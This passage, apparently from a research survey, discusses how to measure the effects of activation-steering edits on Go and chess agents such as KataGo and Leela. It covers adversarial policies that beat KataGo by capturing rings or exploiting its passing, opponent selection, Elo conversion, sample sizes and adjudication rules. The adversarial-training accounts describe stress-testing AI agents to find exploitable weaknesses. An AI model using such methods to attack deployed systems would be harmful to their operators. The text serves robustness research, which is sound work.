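| Nine rounds, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

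In the first row's attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from taking one back. The other attacks all capture rings of various shapes. The transformer also lost, so the weakness does not depend on convolutions. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which an agent meets only opponents that reason as it does.

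The defences had some effect. The adversary in the fourth row won only 4% of games once the victim had 4,096 visits. But the nine rounds made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, since the original network beat the final one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Beating the transformer is less impressive than its row suggests, because the transformer had far less training than KataGo and reached only the level of top human players, at 32,768 visits. Training its adversary took more than four times as much compute as training the transformer, although most of that compute went into the original adversary it started from.

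*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a more encouraging result. Its network mixes convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the average probability of a successful ring attack from 70% to 24%. But Tseng and colleagues note that the tests used ring positions from the original study, so the result measures resistance to an existing adversary. KataGo's developer had reduced that adversary's wins to zero, but retraining the adversary brought them back. The hybrid network might hold up better, but testing this would require a new adversary.

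No later Go study seems to have reported a defence that withstands retraining. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, and later networks may be harder to beat.

### What carries over to an edited agent

The same training would work unchanged against an edited agent. A steering vector stays the same in every game, so the edited network is another frozen victim, and the adversary would query it with the edit switched on. We can only infer what the adversary would find, because no study appears to have trained an opponent against a steered chess or Go agent, although one could exist under another name.

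There is fairly good reason to expect an edit to create new weaknesses. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play training usually finds and removes weaknesses that are easy to exploit. An edit added after training has not been through this process. The patch had not been through it either, and it made KataGo lose in a seki despite being nearly harmless in ordinary games.

In Leela, the best candidate for an edit that an adversary could exploit is the vector that Sandmann and colleagues used to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, because it made Leela fail 129 puzzles it otherwise solved. An adversary might learn to reach positions like these, perhaps by preparing threats that the edited Leela underrates.

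However, the patch was probably easier to exploit than a steering vector would be, because it banned a move outright, after the search, in every position where the rule applied. A vector's effect varies between positions, and tree search can override a change in the policy head, so an adversary might struggle to induce the same mistake reliably. The adversary might also learn to exploit a weakness that the unedited agent already has. If an adversary trained against an edited KataGo won only by capturing rings, for example, its wins would provide little information about the edit.

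An edit can also look like a defence when it isn't one, because adversaries depend on the exact version they trained against. The adversary that exploited early passing beat the strongest KataGo almost every time by the end of its training, but it won only about 22% of games against an earlier, weaker KataGo. Almost any edit that changes KataGo's replies could disrupt an existing adversary's plan. If a researcher edited the channels in layer 26 and the original adversary stopped winning, the ring weakness might be gone, or the adversary might only need retraining to win again.

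### Comparing exploitability at equal training cost

A test of an edit has to compare the exploitability that training can find before and after it, at the same cost. Let W(π, C) be the average score of the best adversary found against agent π with training computation C. For the unedited agent π and the edited agent π′, the difference is

D(C) = W(π′, C) − W(π, C)

The value of the game cancels because it is the same for both agents, so D(C) is the change in the exploitability found. A positive D(C) means the edited agent is easier to exploit at that value of C.

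C should measure computation, not the number of games. The ring adversary used 14% of KataGo's training computation but played fewer than 2% as many games, because games against a victim that searches deeply take a lot of computation. If the edited agent loses sooner, its adversary will also move on sooner to victims that search deeply. The two adversaries could therefore receive very different amounts of computation for the same number of games.

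The choice of C can hide an edit's effect. Against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, the ring adversary won 64.6% of games after 750 GPU-days of training, 94% after 1,206 and 95.7% after 2,223. Suppose an edit lets an adversary reach 94% after 750 GPU-days. D is then 29 points at 750 GPU-days, but it can be at most 4.3 points at 2,223, because the adversary already wins nearly every game against the unedited agent. A researcher should therefore report the whole curve.

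Another comparison fixes the win rate and measures how much computation an adversary needs to reach it. Tseng and colleagues define an agent's training-compute robustness as the least training computation needed to reach that win rate with an adversary that uses no more computation per move than the agent does. The passing patch gives a rough example. The first adversary took about 20 GPU-days to train against KataGo without search. After the patch, the next one needed 164 GPU-days before it could beat KataGo without search, about eight times as much, though the two runs used different sequences of victims.

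The adversary's target win rate against an edited agent has to be well above what a copy of the unedited network scores. If the edit weakens the agent, that copy already wins more than half of the games without further training, so a target of 50% would not work. It also helps to check that the adversary loses to some ordinary player that the edited agent beats, because otherwise the adversary may just be the stronger player.

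Training an adversary gives only an upper limit on how much training is needed to beat an agent, because a better method might succeed with less. The limits for two agents can differ through luck alone. In the nine rounds of alternating training, three adversaries did poorly against the victims they were trained to beat, but the last adversary beat those same victims. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three had got stuck during training. The starting network also matters, since the seki weakness appeared only when the adversary started from an early KataGo network. A fair test would train several adversaries against each agent, using the same set of starting networks.

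Each adversary should then play both agents. If the one trained against the edited agent also beats the unedited agent, the weakness was there before the edit, like the ring. If it beats only the edited agent, the edit may have created the weakness, as the patch did with the seki. But the adversary could also lose to the unedited agent because it predicts the wrong replies. When the ring adversary played two other strong Go programs while using KataGo's network to predict their moves, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games, although humans using the same strategy beat both programs. The researcher should therefore give the adversary the unedited network and some further training before deciding that the weakness is new.

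Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. One is a set of random vectors of the same length, each with an adversary trained against it. The other is an edit with a known weakness, such as one that makes a Go network misjudge ladders. If the adversary trained against that edit does not learn to start ladders, its training is too weak to detect subtler problems.

Researchers may be able to find some weaknesses without training an opponent. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) searched for situations in a football video game where a strong agent does badly. The search repeatedly alters a starting situation and keeps the versions in which the agent does worst compared with a reference agent. For an edited chess agent, the unedited one could serve as the reference. But the search may find positions that no opponent could reach in a game. Wang and colleagues built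 such a position by hand in Go. Black can always win from it with a simple strategy, but KataGo loses as Black 40% of the time when playing itself.

The full comparison would take a lot of compute, since the ring adversary alone took more than 2,200 GPU-days. It could take much less against an agent without search, since the first adversary took 20 GPU-days. Most published edits were made to networks without search, so it would be sensible to start with those.

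## Why the choice of opponent changes the measured effect

Few researchers have the compute to train an adversary for every edit, so most will use an existing opponent, such as a weakened engine or the unedited agent. These opponents fail to punish different mistakes, so the same edit can look helpful against one and harmful against another of the same strength.

### How Stockfish plays badly on purpose

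Researchers often test weak chess models against Stockfish at a low skill level. Stockfish's documentation explains that the engine then compares several candidate moves and sometimes plays a weaker one. A forum user, amchess, in *Stockfish randomicity*, discusses the lines of code that make the choice. They add a bonus to the score of each candidate i:

bonusᵢ = [w(E₁ − Eᵢ) + δrᵢ] / 128

Here E₁ is the score of the best candidate and Eᵢ is the score of candidate i. The number w is larger at weaker levels, rᵢ is a random whole number from 0 to w − 1, and δ sets the size of the random part. The engine plays the candidate with the highest total. The first term adds back most of the difference between a bad move's score and the best score, and the second shuffles the order of the candidates.

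As an illustration, suppose w is 120, δ is 100 centipawns, and there are four candidates, three of them equally far behind the best.

| Lead of the best move (centipawns) | Chance that the engine plays it |
|---|---|
| 100 | 32% |
| 300 | 45% |
| 500 | 58% |
| 900 | 82% |

A 300-centipawn lead is roughly a free knight, and this engine would fail to capture the knight more than half the time. The formula doesn't depend on how hard a move is to find, so the engine is equally likely to miss an obvious capture or a quiet refutation if both gain the same amount.

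A human player rated 1300 will nearly always take a free knight but may well miss a refutation that starts with a quiet move. The blog post *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) describes a model of human chess decisions by Tamal Biswas that takes search depth into account. The model can distinguish skill levels from players' mistakes alone, so these mistakes seem to reflect how deeply the player looked.

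The choice of opponent can reverse the ranking of two edits. Suppose one edit makes an agent set traps, which raise its winning chances by 10 percentage points if the opponent misses a quiet refutation and lower them by 10 otherwise. Another edit makes the agent leave pieces undefended while it attacks, which gains 30 points if the opponent ignores the piece and loses 30 if the opponent takes it. The second edit then scores 20 points better than the first against an opponent that misses both replies, and 20 points worse against one that finds both.

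| Opponent | Misses the quiet refutation | Ignores the free piece | Effect of the trap edit | Effect of the loose-piece edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened engine | 55% | 55% | +1 | +3 |
| Human of similar strength | 70% | 5% | +4 | −27 |
| Full-strength engine | 0% | 0% | −10 | −30 |

The trap edit looks harmless and the loose-piece edit slightly helpful against the weakened engine, but against a human the trap edit would look useful and the loose-piece edit disastrous. The percentages are invented, but a randomly handicapped opponent should generally make edits that cause crude blunders look better than they are.

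### Level 0 with a hundred times more time

Karvonen tested how much thinking time affected his opponent's strength. Stockfish at level 0, with 0.1 seconds per move, played 1,000 games as White against each of three copies of itself. It scored 51% against the copy with 0.1 seconds per move and 45% against the copies with 1 and 10 seconds. Giving the other copy a hundred times as long lowered the score by only about six points, and each score is uncertain by up to three points.

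Most of this follows from how Stockfish's code weakens its play. At a given skill level, it picks its weakened move when the search reaches a depth of one plus the level. At level 0 it picks at depth one, so almost all of the extra time comes after the decision. At level 5 it picks at depth six. Karvonen notes that time matters much more at the higher levels, so a researcher who uses them has to fix the search budget.

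Scores against level 0 still depend on the rules of the test. *Mixture of Masters* started from Karvonen's larger model and measured its score against level 0 at 54.1%, while Karvonen had reported 64% and 69.6% in two versions of his test. *Mixture of Masters* counts a game as lost at the first illegal move. Blocking illegal moves raised the average score of its five strongest specialised models from 64.1% to 77.1%, so this rule could account for much of the gap.

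Level numbers are not equivalent across programs. A user on the Lichess forum traced the site's eight computer levels to Stockfish skill settings from −9 to 20, with separate limits on depth and time. Stockfish also converts a requested rating into a skill level, so 1500 Elo becomes a level of about 1.5.

*Mixture of Masters* also shows why testing at one opponent level is not enough. Its combined model scored 15 points more than Karvonen's at level 0, but the advantage shrank at higher levels. Some shrinkage is unavoidable as scores approach zero. A gain of 50 Elo raises an expected score of 50% to 57%, but raises 5% only to about 6.6% and 95% only to 96.2%.

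### What the other opponents punish

A full-strength engine almost never misses a refutation, so it is good at exposing unsound play. It also makes edits that produce more solid play look better than they are, because it makes almost no mistakes for a bolder agent to exploit. An agent without search will lose nearly every game to it, with or without the edit. If the agent also searches deeply, scores may cluster around 50%, because strong engines draw so many games. Starting from openings that favour one side can produce more decisive results.

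If the opponent is an unedited copy of the agent and the two sides swap colours, the baseline score is 50% by construction, which makes the test very sensitive to small effects. But the copy shares the agent's weaknesses. Repairing a weakness doesn't improve the score if the copy never attacks it, and the copy may not exploit a new weakness that an edit creates. For example, Leela's copy tends to play safe moves, so it might not fully exploit an edited Leela that pays less attention to threats. Similarly, games between the patched and unpatched KataGo did not reveal the seki weakness. The test also needs many openings if both sides always play their top move, because they repeat the same game from the same opening.

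Maia makes errors closer to people's, and its rating input lets a researcher vary its strength. It should fall for traps that catch people and take undefended pieces. If Maia always plays its most likely move, it leaves out the rarer blunders that individual players make, so it would probably play better than the people it imitates. Sampling from its predicted moves brings the blunders back, but each move may then resemble a different player's. Maia also doesn't learn from one game to the next. An edit that leads to positions people rarely reach could make it err in ways that no person would.

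Human opponents online learn as they play. They may recognise a program, look for its habits and share what they find, so an edit's effect can change during the experiment. They also run out of time and resign early. If the site pairs players by rating, most scores will stay near 50% even when the agent improves, so the agent's rating shows the effect more clearly than its score.

An opponent trained as a best response to an agent with one serious weakness can hold the agent's win rate close to 0%, which hides any further weakness. An adversary trained only against the unedited agent makes any edit that happens to disrupt its strategy look better than it is.

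### One network with five sets of ratings

The tournament by Sandmann and colleagues shows how much a measured effect can vary with the conditions. They made sixteen versions of Leela's policy network, one that used only the processed input and fifteen that stopped after successive layers. Cutting off the later layers amounts to a large, crude activation edit.

The sixteen versions and a second Leela network, which fixed the rating scale, all played one another. Each pair played 400 games from 200 openings when the versions chose their top move, and 2,000 games when they sampled from their move probabilities. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the versions as bots on Lichess, where the bots sampled only their first five moves. The table gives the ratings of five versions.

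| Layers kept | Round-robin, top move | Round-robin, sampled | Lichess bullet | Lichess blitz | Lichess rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 351 | 46 | 817 | 545 | 492 |
| First 6 | 993 | 810 | 1071 | 815 | 871 |
| First 12 | 1117 | 876 | 1159 | 946 | 1072 |
| First 14 | 1670 | 1119 | 1622 | 1482 | 1637 |
| All 15 | 2268 | 1367 | 2306 | 2099 | 2237 |

These versions rank in the same order in every column, and the last few layers always have a large effect, but effect sizes vary much more. Removing the last layer lowers playing strength by 598 points in the first column and 684 in bullet, but only 248 when the versions sample their moves. With sampling, even the full network often plays its second or third choice, so it has a smaller advantage to lose. Among the weakest versions, the first six layers add 642 points in the first column and 254 in bullet.

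The bots in the Lichess columns don't search, so they choose moves in the same way at every time control. Yet the version with no layers has a rating of 817 in bullet and 492 in rapid. The 325-point difference must come from the opponents and from the site's separate rating pools.

Those opponents were all other bots, which Sandmann and colleagues attribute to Lichess's policy, so the ratings are weak evidence of how well the agents would play against people. Few weak bots were available, so the early versions met the same ones repeatedly. Games often repeated too, because the bots were deterministic after the opening. All the Lichess ratings have the same stated margin of ±45, even though the bots played between 959 and 2,190 games each. The effect of most steering vectors would be too small to detect with this margin.

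In the round-robin, seven of the seventeen entrants were cut from the same network and had ratings between 993 and 1117. The full network scored 96%, so most of its games could not be used to detect a small improvement. Its rating depends mainly on its games against the second Leela network and the fourteen-layer version. In the sampled tournament, the second Leela network still played its top move and won nearly every game, so Sandmann and colleagues warn that only the differences between ratings are meaningful there.

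Raw scores are even harder to compare. On Lichess, the full network scored about 60% and the fourteen-layer version 56%, although their ratings differed by at least 600 points, because they played opponents of different strengths. The rules for ending games also differed. In the round-robin, Stockfish ended a game once one side was ahead by more than 1,300 centipawns. The version with no layers drew 4% of its games in the round-robin but 24% on Lichess, where it won only 19 of 2,190. Perhaps some of the Lichess draws were winning positions that one side could not finish.

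### When the results go in a circle

Ratings can describe players' results only if strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Go breaks this rule. An amateur can beat the adversary that beats KataGo, but KataGo would easily beat the amateur, so no set of three ratings can describe these results.

One remedy is to give each player two more numbers, x and y, alongside a rating r. The log odds that A beats B are then

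(r_A − r_B) + (x_A y_B − y_A x_B)

The second bracket describes matchups. Suppose every player has the same r, and an edit moves an agent from x = y = 0 to x = 1, y = 0. The edited agent wins 73% of its games against an opponent with x = 0 and y = 1, and 27% against one with x = 0 and y = −1. Its average is still 50%, so a rating based on equal numbers of games against the two would not change. If the researcher adds a second copy of the first opponent to the tournament, the edited agent's average rises to 58%, and the edit looks like an improvement.

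With only the second bracket, the game is purely cyclic. David Balduzzi and colleagues studied such a game, which they called the Disc game, in earlier work on splitting games into transitive and cyclic parts. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) contrast it with the games people actually play. They argue that in chess, Go and similar games, cycles are most common among strategies of middling strength and become rarer towards the weakest and strongest, so the space of strategies is shaped like a spinning top.

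"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" sampled about 1,000 agents for each game. Most used one of two kinds of tree search, with different search budgets and random seeds, and some tried to lose. The paper then found the mixture of agents that no other agent could beat on average, set those agents aside as the first cluster, and repeated the process on the rest. A large cluster means that many playing styles are needed at that skill level. In the real games, including Go on a 3×3 board, the clusters were largest at middle skill levels.

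Go provably contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each strategy uses its early moves to transmit an identification number, reads the opponent's number, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a fixed table. Nobody would play like this, so the proof shows only that the rules allow cycles this long.

*JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the strongest cycles at middle ratings. Middle ratings usually have the most players, which might enlarge the clusters there, but the result agrees with the experiments on sampled agents.

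If the spinning top is a good description, the opponent matters most for agents of moderate strength, such as Karvonen's models and the shortened versions of Leela. But the cycle involving KataGo shows that the opponent can also matter for stronger agents. A sample of tree-search agents on a tiny board was very unlikely to reveal that cycle.

### Settings made for weaker opponents

Leela's contempt setting rescales its win, draw and loss estimates so that it gives higher scores to positions where a weaker opponent could make a mistake.

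In a simplified calculation, assuming a weaker opponent changes Leela's preferred move without changing the network's activations. Against an equal opponent, a quiet position offers a 10% chance of winning and a 5% chance of losing, for an expected score of 52.5%. A sharp position offers a 35% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing, for an expected score of 47.5%, so Leela should choose the quiet one. Allowing for a weaker opponent by adding 1 to the log odds of a win and subtracting 1 from the log odds of a loss raises the expected score to 60.6% for the quiet position and 69.9% for the sharp one, so Leela should now choose the sharp one.

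Contempt would probably look like a mistake if it were tested only against a strong engine. Before testing an edit, a researcher could therefore check the set of opponents by turning contempt on and seeing whether the agent does better against weak opponents and worse against strong ones. If neither effect appears, the tests are probably too insensitive to detect a similar change from a steering vector. The check requires tree search, because contempt changes the values that the search uses, not the policy head.

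Leela would beat most human players almost every time, so an edit that made it somewhat better or worse would hardly change the score. Giving piece odds, where Leela starts without a knight or a rook, lowers its score enough that an edit can visibly raise or reduce it. But a vector fitted to normal positions may not work as well when a piece is missing from the start.

### A panel of opponents

A useful panel would contain opponents that make different kinds of errors, with some strong enough and some weak enough to keep the unedited agent's scores away from 0% and 100%:

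- the unedited agent, playing both colours from a wide range of openings
- Stockfish at two or three skill levels, with a fixed number of positions per move
- an engine limited to a shallow search but without the random handicap, so that it misses deep refutations and still takes free pieces
- a full-strength engine, with odds or favourable openings for the edited agent if it would otherwise lose every game
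- a human-like model at several ratings, with sampled moves, and people if the edit is meant for games against them
- an agent with a different design and training history, which is less likely to share the edited agent's blind spots
- adversaries trained separately against the edited and unedited agents, where the budget allows.

The edited and unedited agents should play every opponent in the test set under the same rules, and the researcher should publish the change in score against each one. An average across opponents is useful only if its weights reflect how often the agent will face each of them. Otherwise, adding another skill level of Stockfish to the set could change the conclusion about the edit.

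## Measuring an edit by the results of whole games

Even against a well-chosen panel of opponents, a change in score is hard to interpret without a scale and a margin of error. A rise of three percentage points can be a large or small improvement, depending on the starting score, or it can be luck.

### What each measure misses

The average score, with a draw counted as half a win, is the most direct measure of an edit in a full-game test because it includes the effects of every altered move and every reply. But very different results can produce the same score. In *LLM CHESS*, the language model Qwen2.5-Max drew 96.7% of its games against an opponent that moved at random and lost the other 3.3%, for a score of about 48%. A player that won 48% of its games and lost the rest would have the same score. Because an edit that turned half of an agent's draws into wins and the other half into losses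 would leave the score unchanged, researchers should report wins, draws and losses separately.

Go also has a final margin in points, which gives more detail than a win or a loss and so may reveal a weak edit's effect in fewer games. But one captured group can shift the margin by fifty points or more, and a program that maximises its chance of winning will often give up points to make a lead safer. If an edit turns wins by 20 points into wins by 2, the average margin falls while the number of wins stays the same. Games that end in resignation have no final margin.

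An engine grades each of the agent's moves to determine its average loss per move and blunder rate. Every game supplies dozens of moves, so these measures need fewer games. However, they make an agent that plays on in lost positions look better than it is. A blunder on the Lichess scale lowers Win% by at least 30 points, so an agent whose Win% is already below 30 cannot commit one. If an edit makes an agent lose its queen on move 12 and the agent then plays another 50 moves, its blunder rate is one in 62, or 1.6%. *LLM CHESS* measured blunder rates of 4.2% for o4-mini at medium reasoning effort and 31.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. Counting blunders per game avoids this problem.

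Illegal moves matter mainly for language models. *ChessArena* (2025) found that 31.1% of decisive games between such models ended because one model could not give a legal move, while 25.2% ended in checkmate. Making fewer illegal moves does not always improve a model's results. *Mixture of Masters* gave its specialised models further training with a reward for legal moves. Nine of the ten then generally completed more games without an illegal move, but the average score of the five strongest fell from 64.1% to 63.6% as they drew more games and won fewer.

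Game length is the hardest measure to interpret. In *LLM CHESS*, o3 at medium effort won all its games against the random opponent in about 40 half-moves on average. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's games were also fairly short, at about 64 half-moves, but 90% of them ended because it failed to follow the instructions for making a move. An edit that shortens games may therefore have made the agent either better at winning or quicker to fail.

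### Converting scores to Elo

The Elo formula gives the expected score of a player rated R against one rated R₀:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₀ − R)/400))

Solving it for the rating difference, with the average score s in place of E, gives

R − R₀ = 400 · log₁₀[s / (1 − s)]

Karvonen's 16-layer model scored 69.6% against the weakest level of Stockfish, which puts it 144 Elo points above that level. With the skill vector added, it scored 72.3%, or 167 points above, so the edit added about 23 points. The table shows all his results converted to Elo in this way.

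| Model and start | Vector added: percentage points | Elo | Vector subtracted: percentage points | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | +2.7 | +23 | −57.7 | −492 |
| 8 layers, normal | +5.2 | +36 | −44.1 | −491 |
| 16 layers, random | +26.5 | +232 | −10.8 | −202 |
| 8 layers, random | +15.6 | +155 | −12.1 | −279 |

Subtracting the vector in normal games seems to have hurt the larger model more in percentage points, but the two losses are almost identical in Elo. The smaller model started from 49.6%, so it had fewer points to lose.

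Ratios are even less reliable. Karvonen's abstract reports that the vector improved the win rate by up to 2.6 times, referring to the rise from 16.7% to 43.2%. The same ratio would mean a gain of 172 Elo if the score rose from 2% to 5.2%, and 851 Elo if it rose from 38% to 98.8%. A score of 69.6% could not rise by that ratio because it would exceed 100%. The ratio also depends on which side's points are counted, since Stockfish's share fell by about a third, from 83.3% to 56.8%.

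Course notes from the University at Buffalo explain that a given difference in Elo means the same thing anywhere on the scale, from beginner to champion, but this is true only as far as the underlying model holds. CHANCE's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* says the model assumes the same spread of performance for every player and leaves out draws, though it still gives reasonable approximations. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) reports that real results did not match the federation's table of expected scores, and that the federation compressed its ratings in March 2024 to correct this. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) tested language models on five board games and found, in all but chess, many loops of models beating one another, which no list of ratings can describe.

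Test conditions can also distort the conversion from scores to Elo. A model that forfeits 8% of its games through illegal moves cannot score above 92%, so its measured advantage over its opponent cannot exceed 424 Elo. If random openings had already decided a fifth of Karvonen's random games, half in favor of each side, the vector's gain in the remaining games would be about 356 Elo instead of 232.

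### How many games a test needs

For n independent games, the standard error of the score is

SE = √[(s(1 − s) − d/4) / n]

where d is the share of draws. Ignoring draws, which makes the estimate slightly too large, Karvonen's 69.6% over 5,000 games has a standard error of 0.65 percentage points. The score with the vector is about as uncertain, so the difference between them has a standard error of 0.91. The 95% interval for the gain is therefore 2.7 ± 1.8 points, or 23 ± 15 Elo. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true gain could be as small as 8 Elo or as large as 38.

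A researcher planning to repeat this test would want a good chance of detecting the gain. For an 80% chance at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₂ − s₁)²

With scores of 69.6% and 72.3%, this comes to about 4,430 games with the edit and as many without it. If a quarter of the games were draws, about 3,100 of each would be enough. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many games.

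*Mixture of Masters* used matches of 100 games but repeated the match against level 0 ten times, so its results can be used to check the formula. Karvonen's model averaged 54.1% in those matches, with 24% draws. The formula gives a standard deviation of 4.3 points between match scores, and the measured value was 4.1. The score from a single 100-game match is therefore uncertain by about 9 points either way, and the difference between two such scores by about 12. The paper also surveyed 13 studies of chess language models. Only five estimated playing strength, and no two of those used the same combination of rating system, type of opponent and number of games.

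Sandmann and colleagues played 400 games per pair in their tournament. With that many games, the effect of a steering vector would show up reliably only if it raised the score against an unedited copy from 50% to about 57%, or 49 Elo. Engine developers look for much smaller effects. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1029* (2025) lists a small simplification to Stockfish that passed its test after 95,136 games with a score of 50.08%.

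Draws can make a small lead convincing. In an example from Stockfish's documentation, an engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. Its score of 58.5% is a lead of only 60 Elo, but it is four standard errors above 50%. Without any draws, the same score over 100 games would be only 1.7 standard errors above 50%. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the engine's testing system therefore sets its thresholds in "normalized Elo", which measures a lead relative to the spread of the results. It also uses a sequential test, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough under a rule fixed in advance. If a researcher keeps checking an ordinary 95% interval and stops once it excludes zero, they will report an effect far more than 5% of the time when none exists.

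### Openings, colours and repeated games

These formulas assume independent games, but agents that always play their top move repeat the same game, and 5,000 copies of one game contain no more information than one. When a developer on the TalkChess forum described this problem, yeni_sekme recommended a file of openings from the Stockfish project (*Testing engines in tournaments*). Karvonen's games avoided this problem because his opponent varied its moves at random.

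Games from the same opening can still resemble one another. Suppose a test plays 25 games from each of 200 openings, and the results within an opening have a correlation of 0.05. The 5,000 games then give only about as much precision as 2,270 independent games. Spreading the same number of games over more openings would give a more precise result.

The two agents should play each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game. Pohl (2025) tests engines from openings that favour White, and Stockfish scored about 93% as White and 43% as Black, or 67.8% overall. An edited agent that played White slightly more often than its unedited counterpart would look stronger even if the edit had no effect.

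When players repeat an opening with colours swapped, the two games are best analysed as a pair. If the opening nearly wins for White, equal players will usually win one game each. Of 60,000 pairs that Pohl counted, 38.9% ended level, about half of them with one win each. Where White wins 90% of games between equal players, treating the games as independent overstates the variance almost threefold. Stockfish's testers therefore sort pairs by their five possible totals, from 0 to 2 points, and so need far fewer games.

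In *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* on TalkChess, Michel (2019) confirmed that the two results in a pair are correlated. He was unsure whether the correlation came from the openings or from the similarity of the engines, which often differ by only a small change. The second possibility matters here because an edited agent and its unedited copy share all their weights.

Pairing also helps when the two agents each play a third opponent. If both start from the same openings and their results correlate at 0.3, the comparison needs 30% fewer games.

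### Unfinished games and favourable settings

Many tests stop games early and assign a result, which engine testers call adjudication. Debian's manual for *cutechess-cli*, a program that runs engine matches, describes two common rules. The program can declare a draw if both engines' evaluations are close to zero after a given number of moves, and a loss if an engine's own evaluation stays below a threshold for several moves in a row. Neither rule is safe for an edited agent. For example, an edit that makes the value head too pessimistic would make the agent resign games it could save. An unedited engine should judge both agents' games instead.

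The threshold can also create an effect. Karvonen's threshold at turn 90 was 100 centipawns, while *Mixture of Masters* gave a full point for any advantage. Suppose a model reaches turn 90 in a tenth of its games with an advantage of 80 centipawns, and an edit raises this to 120. Under Karvonen's rule, those draws become wins and the score rises by 5 percentage points, nearly twice the gain he measured in normal games. If the model instead received its expected score on the Lichess curve, the rise would be 0.4 percentage points.

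A higher threshold reduces this risk but does not remove it. In the forum thread *Cutechess-cli questions*, jdart required a lead of seven pawns, having seen draws from positions where one side was more than five ahead. Another user, syzygy, disagreed, arguing that the engine with such an advantage may have played much better, so giving it a full point could produce more accurate statistics than a draw. For an edited agent, an inability to finish won games may be part of the edit's effect, so it seems better to play the games out where possible and report how many were unfinished.

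Reporting only the best of several settings overstates its score, but less so when each setting is tested over more games. If ten settings work equally well and each is tested over 500 games, the best result will exceed their true score by about 3 percentage points on average through luck. With 5,000 games each, the excess is about 1 percentage point. Testing the chosen setting in new games, from openings not used to choose it, removes this bias.

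### Separating the opponent's part

A full-game test combines the immediate harm or benefit of each altered move with everything that the players do afterwards. The following proposal separates these parts by combining position tests, the performance-difference identity and ordinary engine matches. It uses two opponents, A and B, and has three measurements:

1. Record positions from the unedited agent's games against A and run the edited agent on them. A strong engine estimates how much each altered move changes the expected score, and the researcher adds up the average change over the turns of a game.
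2. Starting from the same positions, switch the edit on for one move, then let the unedited agent finish the game. Compare the result with games in which the agent was unedited from the start, and add up the average difference over the turns of a game.
3. Leave the edit on for whole games and compare the score with that of the unedited agent.

The researcher makes the second and third measurements against both opponents. For the second measurement, B takes over from positions recorded in games against A, so both opponents face the same altered moves. The table shows hypothetical results in percentage points for games of 40 turns.

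| Measurement | Opponent A (weak) | Opponent B (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Engine's estimate of the altered moves | −6 | −6 |
| Edit on for one move, summed over 40 turns | −2 | −5.5 |
| Edit on throughout | −5 | −14 |

Against A, the loss shrinks from 6 points in the first row to 2 in the second. The engine assumes strong play after each altered move, but A often fails to punish the move. The 3.5-point difference between the opponents in the second row is due to their replies, because the positions, the altered moves and the agent's later strategy are the same.

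The difference between the second and third rows estimates the effect of keeping the edit on, including repeated mistakes and drift into positions where the edit works differently. This effect lowers the score by 3 points against A and 8.5 against B, which suggests that B leads the edited agent into worse positions than A does. But games against B might pass through different positions even without the edit. Repeating the one-move test on positions from the unedited agent's games against B would show how much of the 8.5 points this explains.

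The closest existing method is the decomposition by Triantafyllou and colleagues. Its two parts do not always add up to the total effect, and the same problem could arise here. To make them add up, they measure the effect through changes in the state in reverse, starting from the altered action. The equivalent here is to leave the edit on for the whole game except for one move, and add up those differences too. If this gives a loss of 8 points against A where the first method gave 2, the edit's effect on one move depends strongly on whether it is active on the others, and no single figure describes the harm done by individual moves.

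The one-move test needs many games, because a single move rarely changes the result. In the example, suppose the edit changes 5% of moves and each changed move loses 1 point against A. Measuring that loss with a standard error of 0.3 points takes about 44,000 pairs of games, even if the researcher plays out only the positions where the edit changes the move. Playing out every position would take about 400 times as many. The test is feasible for networks without search, but probably requires too much compute for deep search.

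"One move" also needs a clear definition. If the agent uses tree search, the edit should stay on for the entire search that chooses the move. A transcript model may reuse stored activations from earlier characters, so the edit could still affect later moves after the researcher switches it off. Recomputing those activations without the edit prevents this.

### Random vectors and a range of strengths

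The researcher should also play the same games with random vectors of the same length, added at the same layers. With 19 random vectors, a steering vector that was no better than random would rank first of the 20 only 5% of the time. However, a random vector may change far fewer moves than the steering vector. A second set of random vectors, scaled to change the same share of moves as the steering vector, would test whether the steering vector's changes are better or worse than random ones, or just more numerous.

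A range of strengths, both positive and negative, helps to separate the effect of the direction from general damage. Let G(α) be the change in Elo at strength α. Then

direction = [G(α) − G(−α)] / 2

damage = [G(α) + G(−α)] / 2

If adding the vector gains 20 Elo and subtracting it loses 100, the direction accounts for 60 Elo and the damage for −40. For a useful vector, the direction's effect should grow roughly in proportion to α while the edit is weak. The damage should grow more slowly at first and then exceed that effect, so a strong enough edit will harm play whether the vector is added or subtracted. Karvonen's results cannot be split this way because he used different settings for adding and subtracting the vector.

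## What board games can show about steered agents among adversaries

An experimenter can replay a chess position thousands of times, with and without an edit to the agent's activations, and get an undisputed result every time. Few other settings with an opponent allow this, which makes chess and Go attractive for testing steered agents in general. But chess and Go have no hidden information, partly shared interests or conversation, and most strategic settings involve at least one of these.

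### A setting where researchers know the answers

Chess and Go have exact rules and engines that can grade any move. Researchers can also download Leela, KataGo and Karvonen's models, edit any layer, and choose an opponent of almost any strength.

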